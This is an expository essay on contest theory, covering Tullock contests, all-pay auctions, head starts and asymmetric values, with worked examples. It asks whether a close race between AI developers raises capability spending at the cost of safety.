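# Contest Theory on Why Evenly Matched Rivals Exert the Most Effort, and Whether It Applies to AI Safety

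## Contests, effort and the question about AI safety

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies rivalries in which each side spends something it cannot get back to raise its chance of winning a prize. Elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying campaigns, promotions at work and bids to host the Olympic Games are all examples. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, explains that the field studies people who fight over who will own things, while much of economics studies people who trade things they already own. One of the field's best-known results is that rivals spend the most when they are evenly matched. Similar reasoning now appears in the worry that a close race between the companies building the most advanced AI systems leaves too little room for safety.

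### The parts of a contest

Suppose a town wants a new library and invites two architects to submit designs. Each spends weeks on drawings and models, but the town picks one design and the other architect gets nothing. The commission is the prize. Effort is whatever an architect spends to win it, such as working hours or assistants' wages, measured at its cost. Total effort is the sum of what both architects spend. The losing architect can't recover that spending, whereas in an ordinary sale a buyer who fails to get the goods keeps the money.

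A contest also needs a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning, which economists call the contest success function. The simplest one works like a raffle, in which each side's chance equals its share of all the effort. In Corchón's election example, a party that buys three quarters of the advertising has a 75 percent chance of taking office. At the opposite extreme, the side that exerts more effort is certain to win, however small its lead. The two rules differ in decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning.

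How much an architect should spend depends on what the other one spends. To predict the outcome, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. Under the raffle rule, if the commission is worth $100,000 to each architect and both spend $25,000, each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of $25,000 (half the prize, less the cost). If one architect spent $30,000 while the other still spent $25,000, the first would win about 55 percent of the time, but the expected gain would fall to about $24,500. Spending $20,000 instead would reduce it to about $24,400. No other amount does better than $25,000 either, so it is an equilibrium for both to spend that much.

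Sometimes no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the higher effort always wins, an architect who predictably spends $25,000 loses to one who spends $26,000, who in turn loses to one who spends $27,000. Spending climbs until it nears the value of the prize. At that point the architect who is behind does better to spend nothing, so the other can win by spending very little, and the climb starts again. The equilibrium in such a contest uses mixed strategies, in which each side picks its effort at random according to fixed probabilities. Contestants do this "to keep the opposition guessing", as Kirkegaard (2010) puts it in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*. The theory then predicts average effort but not the effort on any one occasion.

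Rivals are at parity when they have equal ability, start from equal positions and value the prize equally. The two architects are at parity if they work equally well, neither starts with the jury's favour, and both want the commission equally. If any of these conditions fails, there is usually a stronger side, which is more likely to win in equilibrium, and a weaker side.

### The standard result and the usual explanation

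In the standard models, total effort is highest when the rivals are evenly matched and falls when one side is far ahead. The usual explanation is that a large gap leads both sides to cut back. Suppose one of the architects is far more talented. The other is unlikely to win whatever she does, so another week of work hardly seems worthwhile, and she does less. The talented architect can then win with less work, so she cuts back too. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

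The idea has been close to common wisdom. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) collects statements of it from the main surveys, including Fu and Wu's (2019) remark that "a more level playing field tends to fuel competition". Drugov and Ryvkin think the explanation has no robust basis, at least for contests where both sides choose their effort once and at the same time.

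One weak point in the explanation is its assumption that a poor chance of winning means a small return on effort. The return depends on how much a little more effort would improve a contestant's chance, and a side with a poor chance may still be able to improve it a good deal. Where winning depends only on the difference between two performances, an extra unit of performance shifts the odds by the same amount whichever side supplies it. The stronger side's response is also doubtful. Drugov and Ryvkin show that in many models a small departure from parity makes one side work harder and the other ease off. Among the commonly used models, they found only one, up to mathematical equivalence, that fits the two-step explanation exactly. Kirkegaard found a case in which a small inequality raises both efforts, because neither side knows exactly how much the other values the prize. The explanation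 therefore needs to be tested in each model.

### Where the models came from

The three standard models grew out of three different puzzles. The oldest concerns rent-seeking. A rent is the extra income that comes from a privilege such as a monopoly licence, and rent-seeking is spending to get one. Gordon Tullock wrote about such spending in 1967, and *The Emergence of the Tullock-Contest* (Buzila, 2018) traces the contest named after him to papers from 1975 and 1980. Other economists had tended to assume that rivals would together spend as much as the privilege was worth. *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 1980, reprinted 2008) argued that they might not, because the average cost of effort can differ from the cost of one more unit. Under the raffle rule, for example, the architects spend a total of $50,000 competing for a commission worth $100,000.

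A puzzle about salaries led to the second model. When a vice-president becomes president of a company, her pay may triple that day, though her skills surely have not. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) proposed that the president's salary is a prize that motivates the people still competing for it. In their model, two workers each invest in skill, luck raises or lowers what each produces, and the one with the larger output receives the larger of two fixed payments. The margin of victory does not affect pay, and the spread between the two payments drives effort.

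Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, asked why so few groups lobby for political favours, and why those that do spend so little compared with what the favours are worth. In their model, contenders value the prize differently, as an established firm and a newcomer might. These differences discourage low-value contenders from competing and reduce spending. Their analysis is an early treatment of the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays.

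### When more effort is unwelcome

These economists differed in what they wanted from a contest. Lazear and Rosen's employer profits from what the workers produce, and would always like to widen the spread between the prizes so that workers invest more. But past some point the extra investment costs the workers more than it yields, and a rival firm can lure them away with a smaller spread. Within that limit the employer wants effort, and so do organisers of sports events and sponsors of research prizes. If effort is highest when contestants are evenly matched, these designers have a reason to make contests more even, for example by giving weaker contestants an advantage. Drugov and Ryvkin point out that policies to level the playing field often rest on this argument.

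Lobbying for a monopoly, by contrast, produces nothing of use to anyone else. *Rent Seeking* (2017), a working paper on the social cost of such contests, counts the resources spent on them as the loss to society. Corchón concludes that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights, yet might subsidise a contest in research and development. If the planner cannot stop a fight, the standard result is reversed, and a lopsided contest is better than an even one because it wastes less.

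Effort can also hurt people who take no part in the contest. Two courier firms that compete on delivery times may drive faster, and pedestrians bear some of the risk. The value of the prize limits how much contestants waste, because each could stay out and spend nothing, so in equilibrium they do not on average spend more than the prize is worth to them. The harm to bystanders has no comparable limit, so it could be much larger than the waste. Total effort is also a less reliable measure of this harm than of waste, because an hour of one contestant's effort may do far more harm than an hour of another's.

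### The question about AI

AI development looks like a contest of this last kind. Developers compete for commercial or strategic leadership, and their effort is the money, work and computing power ("compute") they put into making their systems more capable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that a "neck-and-neck" race would push firms in both countries to release models faster and without prudent safety measures beforehand. It favours policies that would secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic develops frontier models and would be among the leaders, so it has an interest in this conclusion. To support its claim about close races, the paper compares the safety practices of Chinese and American developers, but that comparison does not show how a close race affects either group.

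Rivalry among American firms raises the same worry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competing firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an obstacle to this, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

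The comparison with a contest is imperfect because a model with one prize and one winner leaves out competition that continues after someone wins. Anthropic expects a continuing struggle for advantage, and cautions that the word "race" can suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

With that caveat, the question is whether the risk of serious harm rises as the capability gap between two AI developers shrinks, if the number of rivals and the value of winning stay fixed. The capability gap is the difference in the developers' ability to build powerful systems, before either chooses how much to spend on safety.

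The number of rivals has to stay fixed because it has effects of its own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence and found that splitting the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. But the number of firms doesn't determine how evenly matched they are, since many firms can include one far ahead and two firms can be level. How a gap opens also matters. Holding back the follower lowers the pair's combined ability, while speeding up the leader raises it. Drugov and Ryvkin show that in many contest models such a change in combined ability alters effort for reasons unrelated to inequality.

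For contest theory to support the answer "yes", three things must be true, and each is a question in its own right:

1. Does parity raise the effort that developers put into capability?
2. Does that effort come out of safety?
3. Does the resulting loss of safety raise the risk of harm?

The claim that parity raises capability effort applies the standard contest result to AI, so it is open to all the same doubts. Evidence that competition speeds up development does not settle it. Gan, for instance, considers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, a figure he takes from a published scenario, and a shared rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. This compares racing with coordination, so it does not show whether evenly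 matched rivals race harder than unequal ones.

More effort on capability doesn't have to mean less effort on safety either. It does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Gan adds a third use of compute, serving customers. At full speed, his labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers. He holds the safety share constant, so faster research takes compute only from customers. A developer may also raise new money and spend more on everything. But safety can suffer even when its budget is intact, if a developer in a hurry cuts short the tests it would otherwise run before a release. Anthropic's warning is mainly about this.

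How much harm results from cutting safety effort depends on what makes AI dangerous. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, while a coordinated slowdown lowers it to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption from the same scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the levels, but it illustrates how speed could be dangerous even if no developer took anything from safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms don't choose safety spending. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at its own steady rate, so a follower who works harder without overtaking adds nothing to the danger. The follower's haste would matter a great deal if a failure at any developer could cause the disaster.

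Even if all three answers were "yes", that would not prove that parity is the most dangerous state, since a gap may bring its own dangers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race and chose between safe and unsafe development. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice.

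## Tullock contests: how effort depends on the odds of winning

The raffle rule is the simplest Tullock contest, and it needs only one change to describe unequal rivals. Suppose the jury finds an hour of one architect's work as persuasive as an hour and a half of the other's. If the stronger side spends x₁ and the weaker side spends x₂, the stronger side's chance of winning is

p₁ = a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)

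where a is the stronger side's advantage, here 1.5. At a = 1 the rivals are at parity. The commission is worth the same amount, V, to both.

### Why unequal rivals spend the same amount

The stronger side's expected gain is p₁·V − x₁. It pays to keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to p₁·V, and to stop where it adds exactly a dollar. By calculus, another dollar raises the stronger side's chance by a·x₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂)², so the stopping point is where

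V·a·x₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

The weaker side's chance is x₂ / (a·x₁ + x₂), and the same reasoning gives

V·a·x₁ / (a·x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Economists call these the first-order conditions. The two left-hand sides are identical except that one contains x₂ where the other contains x₁. Since both equal 1, x₁ and x₂ must be equal, so the stronger and weaker sides spend the same amount.

With equal spending, effort cancels out of the formula for the odds, and the stronger side's chance is p = a/(1 + a). An advantage of 1.5 gives odds of 60:40. Writing x for the common level of spending in either condition gives x = V·a/(1 + a)², which is the same as

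x = V·p(1 − p).

In *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) prove a more general version of this rule. They credit the finding that both sides spend the same to H. D. Mills's 1959 paper on promotional competition, published two decades before Tullock's model.

The side with poor odds exerts as much effort as its rival because the prize is the same for both and the same proportional increase in effort improves each side's chance of winning equally. If either side raises its effort by 1 percent, its chance rises by about p(1 − p) percentage points, which is 0.24 of a point at 60:40.

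### How fast effort falls as the odds lengthen

Measure money in thousands of dollars, so that the $100,000 commission has V = 100. The rule then gives these figures:

| Odds of winning | Advantage a | Effort per side | Total effort | Fall from parity | Expected gain, stronger side | Expected gain, weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1 | 25 | 50 | none | 25 | 25 |
| 60:40 | 1.5 | 24 | 48 | 4% | 36 | 16 |
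| 70:30 | 2.33 | 21 | 42 | 16% | 49 | 9 |
| 80:20 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 36% | 64 | 4 |
| 90:10 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 64% | 81 | 1 |

The standard result is that total effort is highest at parity, but it changes little near parity. If one architect is 1.5 times as persuasive as the other, total effort is only 4 percent lower. Total effort is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one side's probability of winning. This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², so the loss of effort grows with the square of the distance from even odds. To halve total effort, the stronger side would have to be almost 6 times as persuasive, which gives odds of about 85:15.

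If two AI developers were in a contest like this one, a modest lead would hardly change what they spend on capability, but a large one would. It is hard to say how large in practice, because the value of a for a 12-month lead, for example, depends on how much those months improve the leader's chance of winning.

The weaker side never drops out in this version of the model, because its expected gain shrinks as the odds worsen but stays above zero. At 90:10, for example, it spends 9 for a 10 percent chance of winning 100, which leaves an expected gain of 1.

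Effort here means money spent, and what the money produces can rise even as spending falls. If the gap opened because the stronger architect became 50% more productive, she now spends 24 instead of 25, but that 24 does as much as 36 would have done before. An AI developer that found a more efficient way to do research could likewise spend less and still advance faster. The result would be different if the gap had opened because the other side became less productive. A later section discusses what to hold fixed in such comparisons.

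### Does each side discourage the other?

The model can also be used to check the discouragement effect. At parity, both architects spend 25. If the advantage then rose to 1.5 and the weaker side kept spending 25, the stronger side would do best to spend about 24.2. If the stronger side kept spending 25 instead, the weaker side would do best to spend about 23.7. Each side therefore has a reason to cut back even if the other doesn't.

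The two sides then adjust in opposite directions. When the weaker side cuts back, the stronger side can ease off a little further, from 24.2 to 24, which fits the usual explanation. But this easing off makes the weaker side's effort more worthwhile, so its spending recovers from 23.7 to 24. In this contest, the stronger side's complacency therefore partly offsets the weaker side's discouragement.

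In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) show that the second reaction comes from Tullock's formula, not from any fact about the rivals. In every Tullock contest, extra effort by the contestant who is investing more reduces the return on effort for the one who is investing less. They call this suppression. They propose a different contest success function that also allows the opposite effect, which they call empowerment.

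Their research example shows when each might apply. If the leading firm has strong patent protection, its extra research secures more of the field for itself, so a trailing firm's research achieves less. If knowledge leaks through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, the leader's extra research makes the trailing firm's research more productive. If AI developers learn much from one another's advances, they may be closer to the second case, and a Tullock contest would then be a poor model of how they react to a rival's lead.

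This does not overturn the result about parity, because Sorokin and Matros do not compare equal rivals with rivals whose known abilities differ. Their closest comparison uses a version in which each side's cost of effort is random and private, and more uncertainty about costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. At least one familiar finding about differences between rivals therefore depends on an assumption built into Tullock's formula.

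### Adding decisiveness

Some juries are more sensitive to effort than the raffle rule implies. The general Tullock contest allows for this by raising each effort to a power r:

p₁ = a·x₁ʳ / (a·x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

The parameter r measures the contest's decisiveness, or how much outspending a rival raises the chance of winning. Under the raffle rule, where r = 1, an architect who outspends an equal rival by 20 percent wins 55 percent of the time. At r = 2, the same architect wins 59 percent of the time.

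The same steps as before give

x = r·V·p(1 − p)

for each side, and the odds still depend only on a. Decisiveness therefore scales effort up or down without changing how it responds to the odds. At r = 1.5, each side spends 37.5 at even odds and 36 at 60:40, which is again a fall of 4 percent.

This separation depends on where the advantage enters the formula. If each dollar buys the stronger side 50% more work, the exponent applies to the advantage too, and the odds become aʳ to 1. Raising r from 1 to 1.5 then lengthens the odds from 60:40 to about 65:35. A more decisive contest therefore makes both sides spend more at given odds, but it also makes the odds less even.

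### When the rule breaks down

Spending that satisfies the first-order conditions is the best choice among nearby levels, but spending nothing may be better. If the stronger side's chance of winning is p, the weaker side expects to win V·(1 − p) and, by the rule, spends r·V·p(1 − p). It therefore expects a loss whenever r is greater than 1/p.

Häfner and Nöldeke prove that an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists exactly when r is at most 1/p. This limit is 2 at even odds, about 1.43 at 70:30 and about 1.11 at 90:10, so the rule fails at lower values of r in more lopsided contests.

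In a contest with r = 1.5 and odds of 90:10, each side would spend 13.5 under the rule, but a 10 percent chance of winning 100 is worth only 10 to the weaker side. The weaker side would rather spend nothing, which sets off the same kind of cycle as when the higher effort always wins, so at least one side must choose its effort at random.

For years, some economists overlooked this limit and concluded that equal rivals could together waste more than the prize was worth. With r = 3, the rule has each side spend 75, or 150 in total, to win a prize worth 100. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that this is not an equilibrium, since either side would do better to spend nothing. In the true equilibrium, both sides choose how much to spend at random, and their average total spending never exceeds the value of the prize. In a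 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt with r = 3, average total spending was 84 percent of the prize, compared with the 150 percent given by the rule.

### Contests fought on several fronts

Rivals often compete in several areas at once, as two AI developers might in coding, search and robotics. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) models two sides with unequal costs that fight several battles at the same time. Each battle is a Tullock contest, and the prize depends on how many battles each side wins.

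Both sides again spend the same amount in each battle. That amount is r·p(1 − p) times the extra prize a side can expect from winning one more battle, where p is now the chance of winning a single battle. Total spending depends heavily on how the prize is awarded. If the sides split the prize in proportion to their victories, each side spends r·V·p(1 − p) across all the battles, the same as in a single contest.

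If the side that wins the most battles takes everything, winning one more battle matters only when the others are split evenly. An even split becomes less likely as the rivals become less equal, so effort falls faster than in a single contest. With three battles and odds of 70:30 in each, total spending is 29 percent lower than between equal rivals, compared with 16 percent lower in a single contest.

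Much of the difference arises because a small edge in each battle becomes a larger edge in the whole contest. A side with a 70 percent chance in each of three battles has a 78 percent chance of winning at least two. In a single contest with odds of 78:22, spending would be 32 percent lower than at even odds, which is close to the 29 percent. So with three battles, p(1 − p) still roughly predicts how much effort falls, provided p is the chance of winning the prize rather than a single battle.

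However, the limit on decisiveness becomes tighter. Fan and colleagues can guarantee an equilibrium in fixed efforts for any cost gap and any prize rule that treats both sides alike only if r is at most 1/2 with three battles and 1/4 with seven. Above those levels, a weak enough side would sometimes rather withdraw. Some rules allow a higher r, and the proportional rule works up to r = 1 for any number of battles.

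### When one side wants the prize more

So far the rivals have differed in ability, but they can also differ in how much they want to win. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, call the first difference strength and the second motivation. The two have different effects on how much each rival spends.

Let the prize be worth v₁ to one side and v₂ to the other, and return to the raffle rule with no advantage in ability. The first-order conditions now give

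x₁ = v₁·p(1 − p) and x₂ = v₂·p(1 − p).

Each side spends in proportion to its own value, so the first side's chance is p = v₁/(v₁ + v₂). Adding the two efforts gives (v₁ + v₂)·p(1 − p), and putting in the value of p gives

total effort = v₁·v₂ / (v₁ + v₂).

Total effort is half the harmonic mean of the two values, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. The less motivated side therefore has the greater influence on the total. If the prize is worth 50 to one side, total effort stays below 50 however much the other side values winning. *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests* (Fu and Wu, 2018) gives the general form of the underlying rule, in which any contestant's effort is p(1 − p) times its value times its exponent, however many contestants there are.

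If the commission is worth 100 to each architect, each spends 25 and the total is 50. If it is worth 150 to one and 50 to the other, the odds are 75:25 and the total falls to 37.5. The architect who values it more spends 28.1, which is more than in the even contest, but the other spends only 9.4.

The change can be split into two steps. First, the weaker side's value falls from 100 to 50, and both sides reduce their effort, the stronger to 22.2 and the weaker to 11.1. Then the stronger side's value rises from 100 to 150, which raises its effort to 28.1 and lowers the weaker side's to 9.4. So the stronger side does relax when its rival values the prize less, but it ends up exerting more effort than at parity because it values the prize more than it did before.

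A gap in ability that produced the same 75:25 odds would give the same total effort, but the two sides would contribute equally instead of the more motivated side contributing most of it. With a common prize of 100, each side would spend 18.75, for a total of 37.5. If the danger in an AI race came mainly from the leader's haste, a gap in ability would reduce that danger, while a gap in motivation like this one could increase it, even though total effort fell equally in both cases.

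Strength can also make up for weaker motivation, as Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues report from earlier work by Baik. Suppose the side that values the prize at 50 is three times as effective per dollar as the side that values it at 150. The odds are then even, and the two sides spend 12.5 and 37.5, which brings the total back to 50. In a two-sided contest with given values, total effort depends on how even the odds are, and rivals can have even odds without being alike. A contest organiser can also even the odds with a handicap, which a later section discusses.

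### A third contestant

AI development has more than two serious competitors, and with three or more contestants, some may stay out altogether. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) analyzes contests under the raffle rule in which contestants differ in effectiveness, cost and value. Such a contest always has exactly one equilibrium, in which at least two contestants are active.

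When contestants differ only in how much they value the prize, the formulas in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) imply that a third contestant exerts effort only if she values the prize at more than the total effort the first two would exert without her. Against two architects who each value the commission at 100, a third joins only if she values it at more than 50. Against a pair who value it at 150 and 50, she joins if she values it at more than 37.5. Some rivals who would join against a lopsided pair therefore stay out when the first two are evenly matched. When a third contestant does join, total effort rises, which offsets part of the fall caused by the gap between the first two.

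### Decisiveness and unequal values together

When the prize values differ, r no longer just scales effort, because a more decisive contest also makes the odds less even. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) shows that total effort first rises with r and then falls. The peak always lies in the range where both sides choose fixed efforts.

The more unequally the two sides value the prize, the lower the level of decisiveness (r) that maximises total effort. If the prize is worth 100 to one side and 90 to the other, Sahm's formulas put total effort at 47 when r = 1 and at a peak of 86 when r is about 1.8. For values of 100 and 10, total effort peaks at 10.7 when r is only about 0.67, and falls to 9.1 by r = 1. Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, found the same pattern for differences in ability.

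As a result, a gap reduces effort more in a decisive contest. At r = 1, the nearly equal pair exerts about five times as much effort as the very unequal pair. Once r exceeds 2, it exerts more than fifteen times as much, 85.5 against 5.5. Raising r further does not change average effort, which is the same as in an all-pay auction.

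## All-pay auctions: when the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bid wins and every bidder pays, so luck plays no part. Here, a bid represents effort. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotions among the contests economists have modelled this way. The results below do not require luck to be completely absent, because a very decisive Tullock contest between two sides has the same average effort.

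Suppose the jury always picks the design with more work behind it. Then no fixed pair of effort levels is stable, because at least one architect can do better by working less and still winning, working slightly more than the other, or giving up. This is true whether or not they value the commission equally.

### The equilibrium with unequal values

Both sides must therefore choose their bids at random. A side will do this only if every bid it might choose gives it the same expected gain, since otherwise it would always choose the best one. That condition is enough to work out the equilibrium.

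Let the prize be worth v₁ to the stronger side and v₂ to the weaker side, with v₁ at least as large as v₂. The weaker side never bids more than v₂, because it would lose money even if it won. The stronger side can secure a gain of v₁ − v₂ by bidding just over v₂. It cannot expect more, because its highest bid would have to be below v₂. The weaker side could then top that bid and make a profit, but competition leaves it with an expected gain of zero.

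Now write F₁(x) for the probability that the stronger side bids x or less, and F₂(x) for the same probability for the weaker side. A weaker side that bids x wins with probability F₁(x), so its expected gain is zero at every bid if

v₂·F₁(x) − x = 0, which gives F₁(x) = x/v₂.

The stronger side therefore bids uniformly between 0 and v₂, with every amount in that range equally likely. For the stronger side to gain v₁ − v₂ at every bid,

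v₁·F₂(x) − x = v₁ − v₂, which gives F₂(x) = 1 − v₂/v₁ + x/v₁.

At x = 0 this equals 1 − v₂/v₁, the probability that the weaker side bids nothing. Otherwise, like the stronger side, it bids uniformly between 0 and v₂. With two bidders, this is the only equilibrium. Baye and colleagues credit it to Hillman and Riley.

The stronger side spends v₂/2 on average. The weaker side also spends v₂/2 on average when it bids, but it bids only with probability v₂/v₁. Adding the two gives

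total effort = (v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁),

the formula that Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1990) explain in the same way in the working-paper version of their article. The table compares it with the raffle rule.

| Values | Stronger side's average effort | Weaker side's average effort | Total effort | Stronger side's chance of winning | Total under the raffle rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
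| 200 and 100 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 75% | 66.7 |
| 150 and 50 | 25 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 83% | 37.5 |

When the architects are evenly matched, their combined spending on average equals the full value of the commission, and neither expects a net gain. Half the time, they together spend more than the commission is worth.

### Why a stronger favourite lowers total effort

When the value one architect places on winning rises from 100 to 200, total effort falls from 100 to 75 in the all-pay auction but rises from 50 to 66.7 under the raffle rule. In the raffle, spending another dollar always slightly improves her chance of winning, so she spends more when she values winning more, and her effort rises from 25 to 44.4. In the all-pay auction, she gains nothing by bidding above 100 because her rival never bids more than that, so her average effort stays at 50.

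Her rival does bid differently. If the rival bid as before, the favourite would do best to bid 100 every time, as Kirkegaard explains, and the rival could then never win. The equilibrium holds only if the rival bids nothing half the time, which makes low bids attractive to the favourite again. The weaker side therefore often gives up, as the discouragement effect implies, but the stronger side doesn't reduce its effort.

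Doubling one side's value also does two things at once, since it makes the values less equal and raises their sum. Yoon (2017), in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, separates these into a relative effect and an absolute effect. In the all-pay auction,

total effort = ½ × (v₁ + v₂) × (v₂/v₁).

When two rivals each value the prize at 100, total effort in the all-pay auction is 100. If one value is twice the other but the sum is still 200, the values are 133.3 and 66.7, and total effort falls to 50. Raising both values by half, to 200 and 100, brings total effort only to 75. Under the raffle rule, the same two changes take total effort from 50 to 44.4 and then to 66.7. Inequality reduces effort in both contests, but in the raffle the larger stakes more than make up for it.

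### When one side is more able

Baye and colleagues point out that a higher value can also represent greater ability. Their formulas then give the amount of work each side does, which must be converted to find its cost. Suppose both architects value the commission at V, but the stronger gets a times as much work from each dollar. She does V/2 of work on average, which costs her V/(2a). Her rival does less work but gets less from each dollar, and so also spends V/(2a) on average. Total effort, measured by cost, is therefore V/a.

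The two sides spend equal amounts, as they do in a Tullock contest when they differ only in ability, but the total is far more sensitive to the gap. An advantage of 1.5 lowers total effort by a third in the all-pay auction, compared with only 4 percent under the raffle rule. An advantage of 1.1 lowers it by 9 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent. Total effort peaks at parity under both rules, but the peak is rounded in the raffle and sharp in the all-pay auction, so even a small departure from parity matters in the auction.

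### When one side starts ahead

A lead in capability may be closer to a head start than to a difference in how much the rivals value the prize. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, uses head starts to represent incumbency, earlier investment and better technology. Suppose both architects value the commission at V and work equally well, but the first has drawings left over from an earlier project that the second would have to spend h to match. The jury compares h plus the first architect's new spending with the second's total spending.

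If h is at least V, catching up would require spending at least V, so neither side spends anything. If h is smaller, the side behind never spends more than V, so the side ahead can guarantee a win by spending V − h, and its expected gain is h. The side behind expects to gain nothing. It never spends an amount between 0 and h, because it would still lose.

Let F₁(y) and F₂(y) now be the probabilities that the side ahead and the side behind finish with a score of y or less. For every score between h and V, the side behind must expect zero and the side ahead must expect h:

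V·F₁(y) − y = 0

V·F₂(y) − (y − h) = h

Both probabilities are therefore y/V. At y = h they equal h/V, which means that each side spends nothing with probability h/V. Otherwise each side's score is uniform between h and V. To reach such a score the side ahead spends (V − h)/2 on average, and the side behind, which has no drawings to start from, spends (V + h)/2. Multiplying by the probability of spending anything gives

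side ahead: (V − h)²/(2V)

side behind: (V² − h²)/(2V)

total effort: V − h.

There is a quick way to check the total. One of the two always wins a prize worth V, and their expected gains add up to h, so they must be spending V − h between them. For V = 100 the formulas give:

| Head start | Chance that each side spends nothing | Side ahead, average effort | Side behind, average effort | Total effort | Side ahead's chance of winning |
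|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40.5 | 49.5 | 90 | 50.5% |
| 30 | 30% | 24.5 | 45.5 | 70 | 54.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 80 | 80% | 2 | 18 | 20 | 82% |

With a head start of 30, the side behind gives up 30 percent of the time. When it does compete, its effort is at least 30 and averages 65, compared with 50 at parity. The side ahead benefits mostly by exerting less effort, and wins only slightly more often than its rival.

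This agrees with the published theory. Siegel solves an example with two sides and a prize of 1 and finds the same probabilities, and his general formula for total spending reduces to V − h when two contestants compete for one prize. The expected gains follow from a payoff formula in Siegel (2009), *All-Pay Contests*. Konrad studied the two-sided case earlier, in 2002 and 2004. Siegel also proves that, for any number of prizes, contestants with larger head starts never spend more than those with smaller ones. He notes that this reverses the ranking found when contestants differ in how much they value winning.

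For AI, that reversal means the source of a lead matters. A leader that is ahead because it wants to win more does most of the spending, but when the lead comes from past work, the follower does most of it (65 percent of the total at a head start of 30, and 90 percent at 80). A policy concerned with the follower's haste could not assume that a wider gap makes the follower less hasty, at least when the follower decides to compete.

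The effect of a head start also depends on its size relative to the prize. If winning were worth 1,000 and catching up still took 30 units of effort, total effort would be 970, only 3 percent less than at parity. A given lead therefore reduces developers' effort by a smaller percentage when they think more is at stake. Anything that makes catching up easier, such as copying the leader's published methods, also shrinks the head start.

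Total effort depends only on the difference between the starting positions. It falls by 30 whether the leader moves 30 ahead or the follower drops 30 back. The effect on the better design, however, depends on how the gap arose. If both architects start from nothing, the better design contains 66.7 of work on average, and a head start of 30 for one of them raises this only to 67.6. If both start with 30 and one loses it, the average falls from 96.7 to 67.6. When the danger depends on how capable the best system is, two gaps of the same size could therefore have quite different consequences.

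### Head starts under the raffle rule

Part of this result also holds in contests where the highest bid doesn't always win. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, study a raffle in which head starts count as tickets, and observe that a favoured contestant substitutes the head start for effort. With two equal rivals and V = 100, each wants a score of 25. If one has a head start of 10, that contestant puts in 15 to reach 25, while the other still puts in 25. The odds stay even, and total effort falls from 50 to 40.

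In this example, the whole reduction in effort comes from the side ahead, while the side behind exerts as much effort as it would without the head start. Total effort falls by exactly the size of the head start, as in the all-pay auction, until the head start reaches 25 and the side ahead exerts no effort. The earlier finding that a modest advantage barely changes effort under the raffle rule therefore applies to an advantage that multiplies effort, such as more productive researchers, but not to one that adds to effort, such as a model already built, which reduces total effort even when it is small.

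### More bidders, and bids in large steps

A third contestant often makes no difference in an all-pay auction. If three sides value the prize at different amounts, the one with the lowest value bids nothing. If they value it equally but some have a head start, the one furthest behind bids nothing, and total effort equals the prize's value, V, minus the gap between the first two. If AI development were a contest of this kind, the gap between the leader and the runner-up would determine how hard developers pushed, and the third developer's position would not matter.

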